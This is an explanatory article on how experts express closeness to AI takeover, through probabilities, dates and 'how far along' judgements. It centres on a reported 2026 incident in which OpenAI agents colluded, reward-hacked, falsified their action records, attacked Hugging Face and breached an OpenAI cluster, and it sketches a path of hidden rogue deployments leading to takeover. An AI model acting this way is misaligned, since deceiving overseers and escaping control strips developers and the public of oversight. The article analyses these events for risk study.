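# Expert judgements of how far along the path to AI takeover we are

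## Position, date and probability: three ways to say how close AI takeover is

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain irreversible control over humanity's future against human wishes. None has happened, and researchers disagree about how likely one is. Those who take the prospect seriously describe how close it is in different ways. Some give a probability, some give a date, and others estimate how far along the path to takeover the world already is, such as a third of the way.

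A statement about position is a distance judgement, which estimates in words or rough numbers how much of the path to an outcome has been covered. A prominent example dates from August 2026, after AI agents run by OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the attack, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the misbehaviour of six months before, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She did not give a probability or a date for takeover.

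### What counts as a takeover

Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* describes AI takeover in the usual sense as a group of AI systems having firm political control of the world, ordering people about and holding a monopoly on violence. This does not require that people die, and AI systems that held all the power might leave billions alive. AI could also help to kill billions of people without ever holding power, for instance by making wars more destructive.

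Paul Christiano, who once led language-model alignment at OpenAI (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people want), put numbers on these differences in 2023. Young (2023), in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, reprints them:

| Outcome | Probability | How it divides |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AI systems that humans build; 7% from smarter systems that those AIs build later |
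| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without takeover; 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

Nearly half of the probability of mass death involves no takeover, and roughly half of the takeover probability involves no mass death. The second ratio is approximate because the deaths have a ten-year limit, while the table gives no time limit for takeover. Takeover also makes up slightly less than half of the 46% probability of a ruined future. Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, so the exact ratios mean little. Even so, takeover, mass death and a ruined future are separate events, and a person can fear one much more than another.

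Takeover also doesn't follow automatically once machines reach human level. A firm might run systems that beat its whole staff at every task and still be in charge, because it could switch them off. Christiano thought takeover less likely than not even in the ten years after AI becomes powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would have to get much better at before catastrophe became possible: long-term planning on its own, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. A system could be excellent at most office jobs and poor at several of these skills.

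The definition also excludes a person seizing power with the help of AI, since a human would be in control. One commenter on Young's post used that case to question the word "irreversibly". The commenter thought that a future in which AI keeps an immortal dictator in power, and the dictator mellows after some thousands of years, should count as neither good nor permanently ruined. The word is also hard to apply to AI takeover, because people living through a loss of control could not easily tell whether it was permanent.

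Takeover is hardest to distinguish from gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence in which no AI system seizes power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the term in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today for two reasons. People steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people. In the United States, for example, labour receives around 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up around 70%.

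If AI did the work better than people, firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose to firms that did not. Wages would fall, and households would have less to spend. A state that relied on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Citizens might try to protect their incomes through politics, but companies that profited from replacing them could use their growing wealth to shape policy. At each step, people would hand over some control because they benefited from doing so, and no AI would have to plot a takeover.

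Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher ending. Under relative disempowerment, people may stay rich through capital ownership or a basic income, but they lose their say over the economy's direction. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, points out that such scenarios assume, openly or tacitly, uninterrupted progress in AI. A slow drift does depend on progress continuing throughout, whereas a sudden takeover needs it only until the seizure.

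A takeover and a gradual disempowerment can end in much the same way, with people no longer deciding anything that matters and unable to regain power. But judging how close either one is depends as much on the route as on the ending. Evidence that AI agents deceive their overseers is relevant to how far the world has moved towards a takeover, but it has little bearing on whether workers and voters still have influence. Labour's share of national income would be better evidence of that.

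### Probabilities and dates

People usually state the probability as a p(doom), their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. They often don't specify which catastrophe they mean, by what date, or what they assume about how people will respond.

Christiano's estimates show how a probability can mislead when the outcome isn't specified. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2023), he spoke of "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, and also of a 10 to 20% chance of a takeover with many or most humans dead. The Independent's headline, *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’*, gave only the larger number, and the article described the danger as the destruction of humanity. The 50% figure is close to his 46% estimate that humanity will have permanently ruined its future, but his estimate for most humans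 dying was less than half as high.

King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, advises people to say exactly which class of future events they mean. King notes that the podcast host Lex Fridman apparently counts AI killing everyone at any time in the indefinite future, and that other people include nuclear war and climate change. A comment under King's post imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who put the probability of doom at 90% and 5%. Both think it very likely that humans lose power to AI, and neither is much worried that AI will kill everyone, but only Alice counts the loss of power as doom. Someone who heard only their numbers would think they disagreed about the odds, when they actually disagree about whether building AI is worth losing power to it.

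Probability estimates also depend heavily on how people are assumed to respond. Christiano put the chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%, and at something like 50% with the same technology if nobody made an effort to avoid takeover.

A timeline is a forecast of when something will happen, often given as the year by which the forecaster thinks it as likely as not to have happened. Takeover might come years after human-level AI or never, so a timeline for human-level AI is not a timeline for takeover. A date for takeover can mean the day AI systems begin to rule openly or the point of no return, when people who want to reduce the risk lose the ability to do much about it. Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return is the date worth forecasting. It might come years before AI systems rule openly.

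Kokotajlo gives three examples of how the last chance to prevent an AI takeover could be missed before the takeover itself. In one, a superhuman system is still confined to a laboratory, but nobody knows how to align it, other developers are about to build their own, and there is no time to persuade them to stop. In another, fairly weak AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the last, AI that is good at little except persuasion has damaged public debate so badly that neither governments nor AI projects will take the risk seriously. A person who says "takeover by 2035" could therefore mean the date of the coup or the date of the last chance to prevent it. Kokotajlo also allows that influence might drain away over years, and may already be doing so, in which case any single date is an approximation.

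### Why a position gives neither a date nor a probability

A climber has climbed 1,200 metres of an 1,800-metre mountain, so she is two thirds of the way up, and the weather is getting worse. At 200 metres an hour, she will reach the top in three hours. If the last stretch is steep and she manages only 100 metres an hour, she will need six.

She may not reach the summit at all. Suppose the weather has a one in ten chance of forcing her back each hour. Her chance of reaching the summit is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, if the climb takes three more hours, and about 53% if it takes six. If the storm builds and the hourly chance of retreat rises to four in ten, her chance of completing the three-hour climb is only about 22%. Her position is two thirds of the way up in all of these cases.

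It is no easier to work out the climber's position from a probability or a date. A friend who hears that she has a 73% chance of reaching the summit can't tell whether she is near the top in bad weather or at the foot in good weather. If the friend hears "She'll be up by four, if she gets there", she could be climbing slowly near the summit or quickly from far below, and the friend still doesn't know how likely she is to turn back.

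Whether AI takeover happens depends largely on what people do, including regulators, safety researchers and companies that decide to halt a training run. Someone can therefore think the world is most of the way to takeover and still consider takeover unlikely, because they expect people to respond to the danger. It is also possible to think that the process has barely begun and that nothing will stop it. Estimates of position have a further problem, which is that nobody has followed this path before, so it is unclear what "two thirds of the way" would measure. People easily confuse statements about position, date and probability. In the comments on Cotra's post, one reader took six months as her date for takeover, and another explained that it was her guess for a much earlier step.

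### Why people state a position at all

Some people who have thought about AI risk at length find that p(doom) matches no specific belief they hold. They have views about particular outcomes, such as whether machines will displace most workers, whether autonomous weapons will make wars deadlier, and whether AI systems will turn on their makers. These outcomes overlap, and some are much worse than others. These people may never have formed a belief about the probability of all of them together.

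Other experts distrust such probabilities, including their own. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put his estimate at 10 to 20%, but Axios quotes him as saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, declined to give an interviewer a number. According to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he said that he was not particularly confident in his answer, and that routinely asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, attributes the guessing to a shortage of empirical evidence. Lohn says that subjective judgement may be the best thing available, but that analysts can ask experts for something other than a probability.

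Updating a position takes less forecasting than updating a probability of takeover. After an alarming incident, a researcher can say that the world is further along than she had thought if she has a view of the path and of where the incident falls on it. She can revise that view after the next incident in the same way. To update a probability, she has to consider what AI companies and governments will do next and how later models will behave.

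A distance judgement is quick to make because it leaves out the conditions that affect whether and when takeover happens, which are most of what a policymaker would want to know. Most of the complaints against p(doom) also apply to it. Cotra used the word "feels", which is no firmer than the gut feeling Hinton describes. And "the way to takeover" can cover several paths, just as "doom" can cover several outcomes, so two people who both say "halfway" may have different paths in mind.

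Probability also has its defenders. *In partial defence of p(doom)* treats it as a quick way to find out where a person stands. The author takes an answer below 1% as a sign that the person probably hasn't encountered the arguments, while an answer of 80% means the conversation can go straight to what the person should do. The author concedes that the number is of little use to two people who both know the basics. A probability is probably better than a distance judgement for finding out where people stand, because someone who says we are "halfway" to takeover might expect it never to happen.

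### How the asking shapes the answer

Elicitation is the process of getting a judgement from a person. It includes the wording of the question, the format of the answer (a free number, a slider or a choice of phrases) and the setting. Nanda's objection is partly to elicitation, because the number someone gives an interviewer on the spot may differ from the one they would reach after a day's work.

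Researchers often summarise many people's answers with a median or a mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of people. Suppose five people put the chance of some disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%. The median is 5% and the mean is 20%. The 82% answer raises the mean without affecting the median, so a reader who sees only the mean can get quite a different impression of the group from a reader who sees only the median.

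A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by wording the same question differently. For example, "nine in ten patients survive this operation" and "one in ten patients die from it" state the same fact. If patients agree to the operation more often after hearing the first sentence than after hearing the second, the difference is a framing effect.

Researchers can look for a wording effect with a split-sample test, which gives random parts of a sample different versions of a question. Because the split is random, a gap between the groups too large for chance to explain suggests that the wording affected the answers. For distance judgements, researchers could ask half of a sample what share of the way to takeover the world has covered, and the other half what share remains. If the wording made no difference, the two means should add up to about 100%.

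## One investigator's judgement after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI put tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks without supervision, through a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The company meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about ways to cheat. Roughly a third of the exercises were accidentally impossible, and OpenAI had trained the agents to keep trying, which helps to explain why so many turned to cheating. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, Hugging Face's security team had to mount an emergency response, but the attack did no major damage to the company's systems or customers.

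OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on the week from 7 to 13 July. It does not cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own inquiry, its plans for fixing the problems, or a later intrusion in which agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, but the three reported that, apart from the removals they marked, it had taken out nothing important to their conclusions.

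The amount of material was a more serious limit. OpenAI shared over a thousand transcripts, too many to analyse by hand in the time available, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) pointed out that this model had itself taken part in the hacking. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" and said that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also disguised some of the commands they ran. Cotra had unusually direct evidence about one week of the agents' behaviour, but much of it came through an AI model that she could not fully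 check.

### What Cotra wrote

Cotra published *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* on her own site on 28 August, two days after the joint report. She said the opinions were hers and not those of METR or her fellow investigators. Much of the post lists five things she had got wrong beforehand.

She found 1,200 agents working in large teams, when she had assumed that a few had broken out separately or that one had launched several helpers. The agents also had several separate channels of communication. She had read that they were "leaving notes" for each other, but suspected that this was a garbled account of the summaries that agents write for themselves. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the automated scorer, not to steal the answers to their exercises, as she had thought. They had worked out within hours how to generate the answers, but they expected the scorer to check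 how each agent had got its answer. Cotra said later that OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they could have cheated simply by submitting the answers they generated.

The agents' cooperation and concealment also surprised her. Some agents risked failing their own exercises, or ended their runs early, to gather information for the others. Agents also put sustained effort into falsifying the records of their actions. They were trying to fool the automated scorer, but a human investigator would have read the same records.

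Cotra wrote that, compared with the reward hacks that were publicly known six months earlier, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full-blown AI takeover. A reward hack is when an AI system gets a good score in a way that the people who set the task did not intend.

Cotra's judgement was about the incident. She did not write that the world was halfway to a takeover, or that these agents had half of the abilities one would need. The difference matters because the incident ended when Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, and a company that tightens its security after a scare may be less likely to have another. Still, Cotra evidently thought the attack showed something about where AI is heading, since she then forecast what later agents would do.

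Her starting point is the misbehaviour that the public knew about in roughly February 2026, when a typical case involved a single agent that edited a test so that its work would pass, or opened a file of answers. For the end point, the first version of the post linked to the essay *AI Takeover* (Cotra, 2022), which described a full-blown takeover as a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems.

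Readers asked what she meant, and on 30 August she expanded the passage. The takeover she had in mind would involve "first taking over the AI company itself". She also explained what had changed in six months: the number of agents involved, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their unwanted goals were, and how much they deceived. All of these concern what agents tend to do rather than what they can do.

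She thought another jump of the same kind could give agents a strong motive to keep a rogue deployment running inside an AI company. A rogue deployment is a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. She thought the most advanced agents would probably be capable of setting one up within six months, by about the end of February 2027. In the path to takeover she sketched, the hidden agents bring newer and more capable models into the group and tamper with the systems that might expose them. Meanwhile, the company hands more and more of its work to AI, until the hidden agents control the company and the development of its future models. By then, governments and armies may depend on those models so heavily that the agents can seize power by force.

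Cotra called this path plausible rather than likely, and her six months apply only to the first step. The percentage also doesn't quite fit the path. If one jump covered more than half the distance, a second of the same size should complete it, but in her account the second leads only to a hidden group of agents inside one company. She may think the rest would follow without much further change in how agents behave, or the figure may just be an impression, as "feels" suggests.

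The route through the company also relies on the part of the episode that she did not investigate. The agents' entry into OpenAI's own cluster is the closest publicly known event to the first step on her path, and 80,000 Hours notes that there is still no independent account of it.

She also softened her warning in the expanded passage. She had first written that she was not sure there would be another warning shot before it was too late. In the new version, she doubted only that the next one would be as clear, because later agents might cover their tracks better and companies might paper over the problem.

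### The sentence in the press

Mother Jones quoted the first version of the sentence. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* and NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) used the revised one.

| Version | How it presents the judgement | What it compares the attack with | Route through the AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 28 August | "feels like" | Reward hacks of six months earlier | Not mentioned |
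| Cotra, 30 August | "feels like" | Reward hacks of six months earlier | Included |
| Mother Jones | "felt" | "the incidents of six months ago" | Not mentioned |
| Platformer | Cotra "concludes" that it "feels like" | Nothing | Included |
| NPR | "feels like" | "other incidents involving rogue agents six months ago" | Included |

All three outlets applied the figure to the incident, and none turned it into a probability or a date, but they were less careful about its starting point. Platformer reported that the attack was more than half of the way to takeover without saying where the measurement starts. Mother Jones and NPR kept a comparison but replaced the reward hacks with something vaguer. NPR's wording is probably the more misleading of the two, because "rogue agents" suggests agents that had already escaped, while Cotra's examples were single agents tampering with a test.

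Platformer uses the word "concludes" right after describing the joint report's findings, which makes her personal impression look like a result of the investigation. The column does name her Substack as the source, but both Platformer and Mother Jones omit her note that the opinions were not those of her employer or fellow investigators.

Some people who read the original also took Cotra's sentence about one incident as a broader claim about how close the world is to takeover. The commenter who took six months as Cotra's date for takeover listed possible mechanisms, including nanotechnology, a sudden robot coup and nuclear threats, and objected that most would not be available so soon. Another reader, badly shaken by the investigation, quoted the sentence exactly but doubted that takeover was that close and said more warning shots would probably come.

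*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) cites the post for a more modest claim, that things had been much worse than the first announcements implied. Her list of mistaken expectations supports that claim well, whether or not her percentage is right.

### How close other people thought it came

Before the investigation came out, Pueyo (2026), in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, placed the attack at the start of a familiar story in which an AI escapes, becomes uncontrollable, and then neutralises humanity or kills everyone. He wrote that the escape had happened "right on script". He described a single AI that broke out to steal test answers, and the investigators later corrected both details. Although his "dress rehearsal" sounds similar to Cotra's "more than 50%", he relied mainly on the escape. He reported that the AI hid its steps, but he did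 not know about the teamwork or the tampering with transcripts that struck Cotra.

Many alarmed reactions didn't estimate how far along the path to AI takeover we are. In CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, called the hack clear evidence that nobody knows how to build such agents safely. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) wrote that the findings matched old predictions on more levels than he had thought possible. Predictions can come true early or late on the path, so we can't infer from his remark where the attack falls.

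Several people thought the intrusion into OpenAI was more important than the attack on Hugging Face. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose work on dating a takeover distinguishes the point of no return from open rule, told NPR that the intrusion was "much more concerning". In a post that Platformer quotes, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the public evidence was consistent with agents having set up a lasting rogue deployment inside OpenAI, although he doubted that they had. If they had, the first step on Cotra's path would already have happened, and her six-month forecast would have been too slow.

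Alexander Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, wanted AI companies to say publicly whether their agents had ever set up a rogue deployment. He told NPR that the public currently depends on the developers to look thoroughly for such deployments and report honestly, and that the developers were doing neither.

Despite this worry, Patel said that a rush towards superintelligence that nobody knew how to align was still perhaps 5 to 10 years away. He said this in *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, his Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Cotra after the post. These views are compatible because a group of agents might gain a foothold long before any system could use it to take over.

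Computer security specialists mostly took the attack less seriously as a sign of what AI can do. According to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they largely blamed missing precautions and saw no new milestone in AI hacking. The essay takes a position between theirs and the safety researchers'. It accepts that known control methods would have prevented the incident, but argues that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem that needs investment.

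This matters for Cotra's percentage because, if ordinary precautions would have stopped the agents, the attack may be better evidence of OpenAI's carelessness than of how near a takeover is. Cotra could answer that she was comparing what the agents tried to do, which better security wouldn't change. But to take over, agents need opportunity as well as inclination, and the dimensions she listed are all about inclination. Her comparison would put two companies running identical agents at the same point, even if one had strong barriers and the other had weak ones.

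Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objected that the word "rogue" treats software as if it were human and hides important issues. Patel had received similar complaints about his own article, and Cotra replied to them in the interview. She appealed to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which it makes sense to describe a system as having goals if that helps people predict what it will do. She applied the same reasoning to companies and ants, and warned that ants do not want what people want. Her reply justifies describing AI agents as having goals, but it does not show that an agent pursuing a test score is on the way to wanting power.

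### What the agents lacked

Paul Christiano discussed that gap in a series of lectures in November 2026. According to Rob Wiblin's summary in the introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), the hack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

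This judgement of distance gives no number, but in one respect it is more useful than Cotra's. After the next incident, investigators can check whether either missing element has appeared, but they could hardly check whether 50% has become 60%. The remaining gap may also be much larger than "almost" suggests, because the ambition to take over is arguably most of what separates a takeover attempt from an elaborate way of cheating on a test.

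Cotra had already discussed both missing elements with Patel. She said the most important mitigating factor was that the agents barely thought about humans and made little effort to deceive their human overseers. When agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's cluster on 19 July, they were so conspicuous that the security team noticed and shut them down quickly.

She considered this reassurance fragile. The same models write poetry and give relationship advice, so they can reason well about people when the task calls for it. The agents seemed to have taken their research plans from a published paper about the test, and that paper described an automated check. She thought that if it had described human checkers, the agents would probably have made an equally ambitious effort to fool humans. Nobody outside OpenAI can test that guess on the main model involved, because the company has restricted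 access to it. Cotra argued that researchers should be able to run such experiments under tighter security.

On ambition, she argued that an agent doesn't need to want power for its own sake. The agents in July worked within fixed budgets and kept looking for resources that would help with many projects at once. Extra agents that no human knew about, and that had no budget to stay within, would have helped them cheat. So a group that cared only about test scores could still have a reason to set up a rogue deployment. She said that deployment might then outlast its original purpose, draw in each new generation of models and end up working mainly to keep itself going.

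The first half of this argument has some support, since the agents recruited helpers, built shared tools and gave up their own chances for the group. The second half has much less support. The agents in July had a task to finish, and there is no public evidence of a group dropping its task in favour of its own survival. Someone who doubts that agents would do so can accept every finding of the investigation and still think the attack was far from a takeover.

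### Later forecasts

Cotra made her six-month forecast more conditional in the interview. She said a hidden, lasting rogue deployment might already be possible, and if not, it was "quite likely to be possible within six months" unless AI companies greatly improved their security. She lacked the expertise and inside knowledge to be sure, since the difficulty depends on each company's defences. She was even less certain about the later steps, and gave a wide range for when AI systems would outperform human experts in every area. She thought slower progress would give people more chances to notice a foothold of perhaps 100 to 10,000 agents, but it wasn't obvious to her that they would notice it.

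Cotra's earlier forecast was for a different milestone, so the two forecasts don't show that the attack changed her mind about timing. In January, she wrote in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) that a population of AI systems able to survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans was plausible within 5 to 10 years. Agents hidden inside an AI company would not have to be self-sufficient, because people would go on supplying the electricity and chips.

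In November, Christiano also put the chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, assuming no slowdown, according to Patel's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026). In the lectures, he put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He considered the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

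## What a fraction of the way could measure

A runner 26 kilometres into a marathon is more than halfway to the finish. Anyone can check this, because the start and finish are fixed and the distance is measured in equal units. If the organisers moved the finish during the race, she would be a different fraction of the way without having moved. If the distance markers were spaced further and further apart, counting them would exaggerate her progress.

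Cotra's "more than 50% of the way" has a rough start, the reward hacks of early 2026, and an end that she described in words, but it has no unit. She compared several features of the agents' behaviour at once, and there is no set rule for how much extra deception counts the same as a hundred extra agents. Cotra presumably weighed these features by feel, but someone building an index would have to choose a weight for each.

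### What different scales allow

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by what people can properly do with their numbers. He was a psychologist, and according to Penn State's *Attribute Measurement Scales*, he wanted social scientists to be able to measure things that they could not simply count. His lowest level, the nominal scale, only labels things, like the numbers on football shirts. The higher levels also put things in order:

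| Scale | What the numbers show | Example | What "half way" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Hardness of minerals | Nothing definite, because the gaps may differ in size |
| Interval | Order and equal gaps | Temperature in Celsius | The midpoint between two chosen temperatures |
| Ratio | Order, equal gaps and a true zero | Length, or temperature in Kelvin | The midpoint, and also half of an amount |

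"Half way" between two points needs only an interval scale. Water freezes at 0°C and boils at 100°C, so 50°C is half way. In Fahrenheit these temperatures are 32, 212 and 122, and 122 is still half way between the other two. "Half as hot" needs a scale with a true zero. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reprints a later version of Stevens's table, which lists position under both interval and ratio scales. Finding the midpoint between two towns requires only equal units of distance, such as kilometres. If one town is chosen as the start, it also makes sense to say that one car has gone twice as far as another.

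An ordinal scale allows much less, because even a correct ranking contains no information about the size of the gaps. Geologists, for example, rank minerals by which scratches which, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. Corundum, the mineral in rubies and sapphires, is at 9, which is eight ninths of the way up the scale from talc to diamond. But when laboratories press a hard point into each mineral, they find that diamond is several times as hard as corundum, so by that measure corundum is less than half way.

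"More than half way" is an interval claim, because it compares the distance covered with the distance left. Cotra's evidence supports only an ordinal claim, about which events are further along. Almost everyone would agree that hundreds of agents cooperating to attack another company are further along than one agent editing a test, but there is no comparable evidence that the gap between those two events is larger than the gap between the attack and a takeover. An interviewer could look for some by asking her to place several events, such as a lasting rogue deployment and control of an AI company, on one line and then checking whether the gaps are consistent.

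### Steps and doublings

Counting steps seems to avoid this problem, since each step is either done or not, but the count doesn't measure how likely a takeover is. Suppose a takeover requires ten steps in order, and AI systems have completed six, or 60%. If each remaining step has a 50% chance of success once the steps before it have succeeded, the chance of completing all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance, the chance of completing all four is about 66%, roughly ten times as high for the same count.

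Multiplying the percentages like this is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose all four remaining steps depend on whether agents can hide from the company's monitors, and there is a 50% chance that they can. If they can, they will complete every step, and if they can't, they will fail at the first. The chance of completing the path is then 50%, but someone who judged each step in isolation would give each a 50% chance and might wrongly multiply these to get about 6%.

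The count also depends on who writes the list. If another analyst splits the first of the ten steps into five, the same AI systems have completed 10 of 14 steps, or 71%. If the analyst splits the last step into five instead, the same systems have completed 6 of 14, or 43%.

When a capability grows steadily, the difficulty is choosing the unit in which to measure progress. Suppose a capability doubles every four months and must double ten times to reach the level at which a takeover becomes possible. If "half way" means half of that level, nine of the ten doublings have taken place and four months remain. If it means five of the ten doublings, the capability is at only about 3% of the required level and 20 months remain.

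Cotra's own comparison shows how much these units can differ. The reward hacks involved single agents, while about 1,200 agents communicated in July. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover required a million agents working together. By number, 1,200 is about 0.1% of the way from one agent to a million. By doublings, it is slightly more than half way. An analyst who cares about time would prefer doublings if the number doubles at a steady rate, while a security team that has to fight the agents off might care more about the number. The phrase "more than half way" could refer to either measure, and nobody knows whether the traits that impressed Cotra most, such as cooperation and deception, grow by doubling.

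### Why something seems close

People often judge how close something came to happening without choosing a unit. When they say that it almost happened, they mean that it didn't happen but was close in some respect. *Propensities and Counterfactuals* (Kahneman and Varey 2012, reprinted from a 1990 article) examines what makes such statements seem right. It distinguishes an outcome's disposition, which is its probability before the episode starts, from its propensity, which changes as the episode unfolds. A poor penalty taker has a weak disposition to score, but if his shot is heading for the corner and hits the post, people will still say that he almost scored, because at one moment a goal looked likely.

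By that standard, a takeover did not almost happen in July 2026. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and it never looked likely that they would rule anyone. This doesn't contradict Cotra, who was comparing the attack's features with those of a takeover. But a reader can easily take "this was more than half of the way to a takeover" to mean "we almost had a takeover", and only the second is a claim about probability.

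An attempt can look close to success without ever having had a chance of succeeding. Psychonomic Society's *May the odds be ever in your favor!* recounts how its writer would lose on lottery scratch cards and think "I almost won that time!" or that one more letter would have won. The printer had fixed the result before anyone bought the card, so a card one letter short never had a better chance than a card with no matching letters. Similarly, an AI incident can share most of its visible features with a takeover and still have had no chance of becoming one, for example because gaining control was never among the agents' goals.

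People's expectations also affect what they are willing to call close. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, studied professional observers of world politics. Experts tended to reject claims that history almost took another course when those claims threatened their preferred theories. Experts whose forecasts had failed were readier to accept such claims, which let them say they had almost been right. Both tendencies were stronger in people who liked simple explanations and firm conclusions. AI researchers probably share them. Someone who has predicted takeover for years has a reason to see the July attack as most of the way to takeover, while someone who has dismissed the idea has a reason to see it as an ordinary security failure. Cotra does not fit neatly into either group, because she had long taken takeover seriously but had expected the details of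 this attack to be milder.

### Near misses as warnings and as reassurance

Dillon and Tinsley argued in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) that organisations learn more easily from obvious failures than from near misses, in which luck helped to prevent the failure. Managers count a near miss as a success, so they feel safer after it, even though the statistical risk may be the same as before.

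In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data about earlier failures, but only one group also read a final paragraph about near misses. A difference in the groups' decisions would therefore show the effect of knowing about the near misses. In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) applied the idea to households, suggesting that people who hear about earlier storms that could have been disastrous but did no harm may see less risk in the next one, and so do less to protect themselves.

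Near misses don't always reassure people. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, examined when a near miss makes people complacent and when it makes them act, using hazards such as a hurricane and a storm approaching an oil rig. The security specialist Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, reports their main result that people who think of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the next danger and take more risks, while people who think of it as a disaster that almost happened become more willing to take precautions. According to PreventionWeb, the researchers call a near miss "resilient" when it makes the system look robust and "vulnerable" when it makes the system look fragile. They argue that every near miss can be interpreted either way.

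Dillon-Merrill (2020) adds in *How near misses* that people with different experiences of near misses will judge the same costs and calculated risk differently, so facts alone may not lead them to act. The story that comes with the facts can change how they react. Much of this evidence comes from people responding to imaginary situations, and the effect may be weaker when their own house or company is at stake.

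The July attack can be read as a sign of resilience or of vulnerability. Hugging Face locked the agents out and suffered no major damage, but the agents' teamwork went unnoticed for days and surprised an expert in the field. The phrase "more than 50% of the way" pushes readers towards seeing vulnerability without adding any facts.

Tinsley and colleagues use "near miss" only for good outcomes that depend on chance, not for disasters that people avert through a last-minute effort, so Hugging Face's emergency response would not make the attack a near miss. Cotra's guess that a different research paper would have led the agents to deceive people is closer to what they mean, because if she is right, luck played a large part in how the episode went.

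### How a nuclear regulator grades close calls

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a more disciplined way to judge how close an event came to disaster. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme looks at faults and incidents at American nuclear power plants and calculates how likely each was to damage the reactor core. A precursor is an event that completes part of a possible accident sequence. *An interpretation of accident precursor data* explains that further events could complete the sequence and leave the core without cooling.

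The idea came from a 1978 review of an earlier reactor safety study, which recommended analysing such partial sequences as they appeared. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its main aim was to estimate the combined risk from all operating plants over a period, and estimating the risk at any single plant was secondary.

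NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. Plant operators report certain faults and incidents, as the law requires. The Idaho National Laboratory compares each report with a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power or a failed emergency pump, and discards about 85% of the reports.
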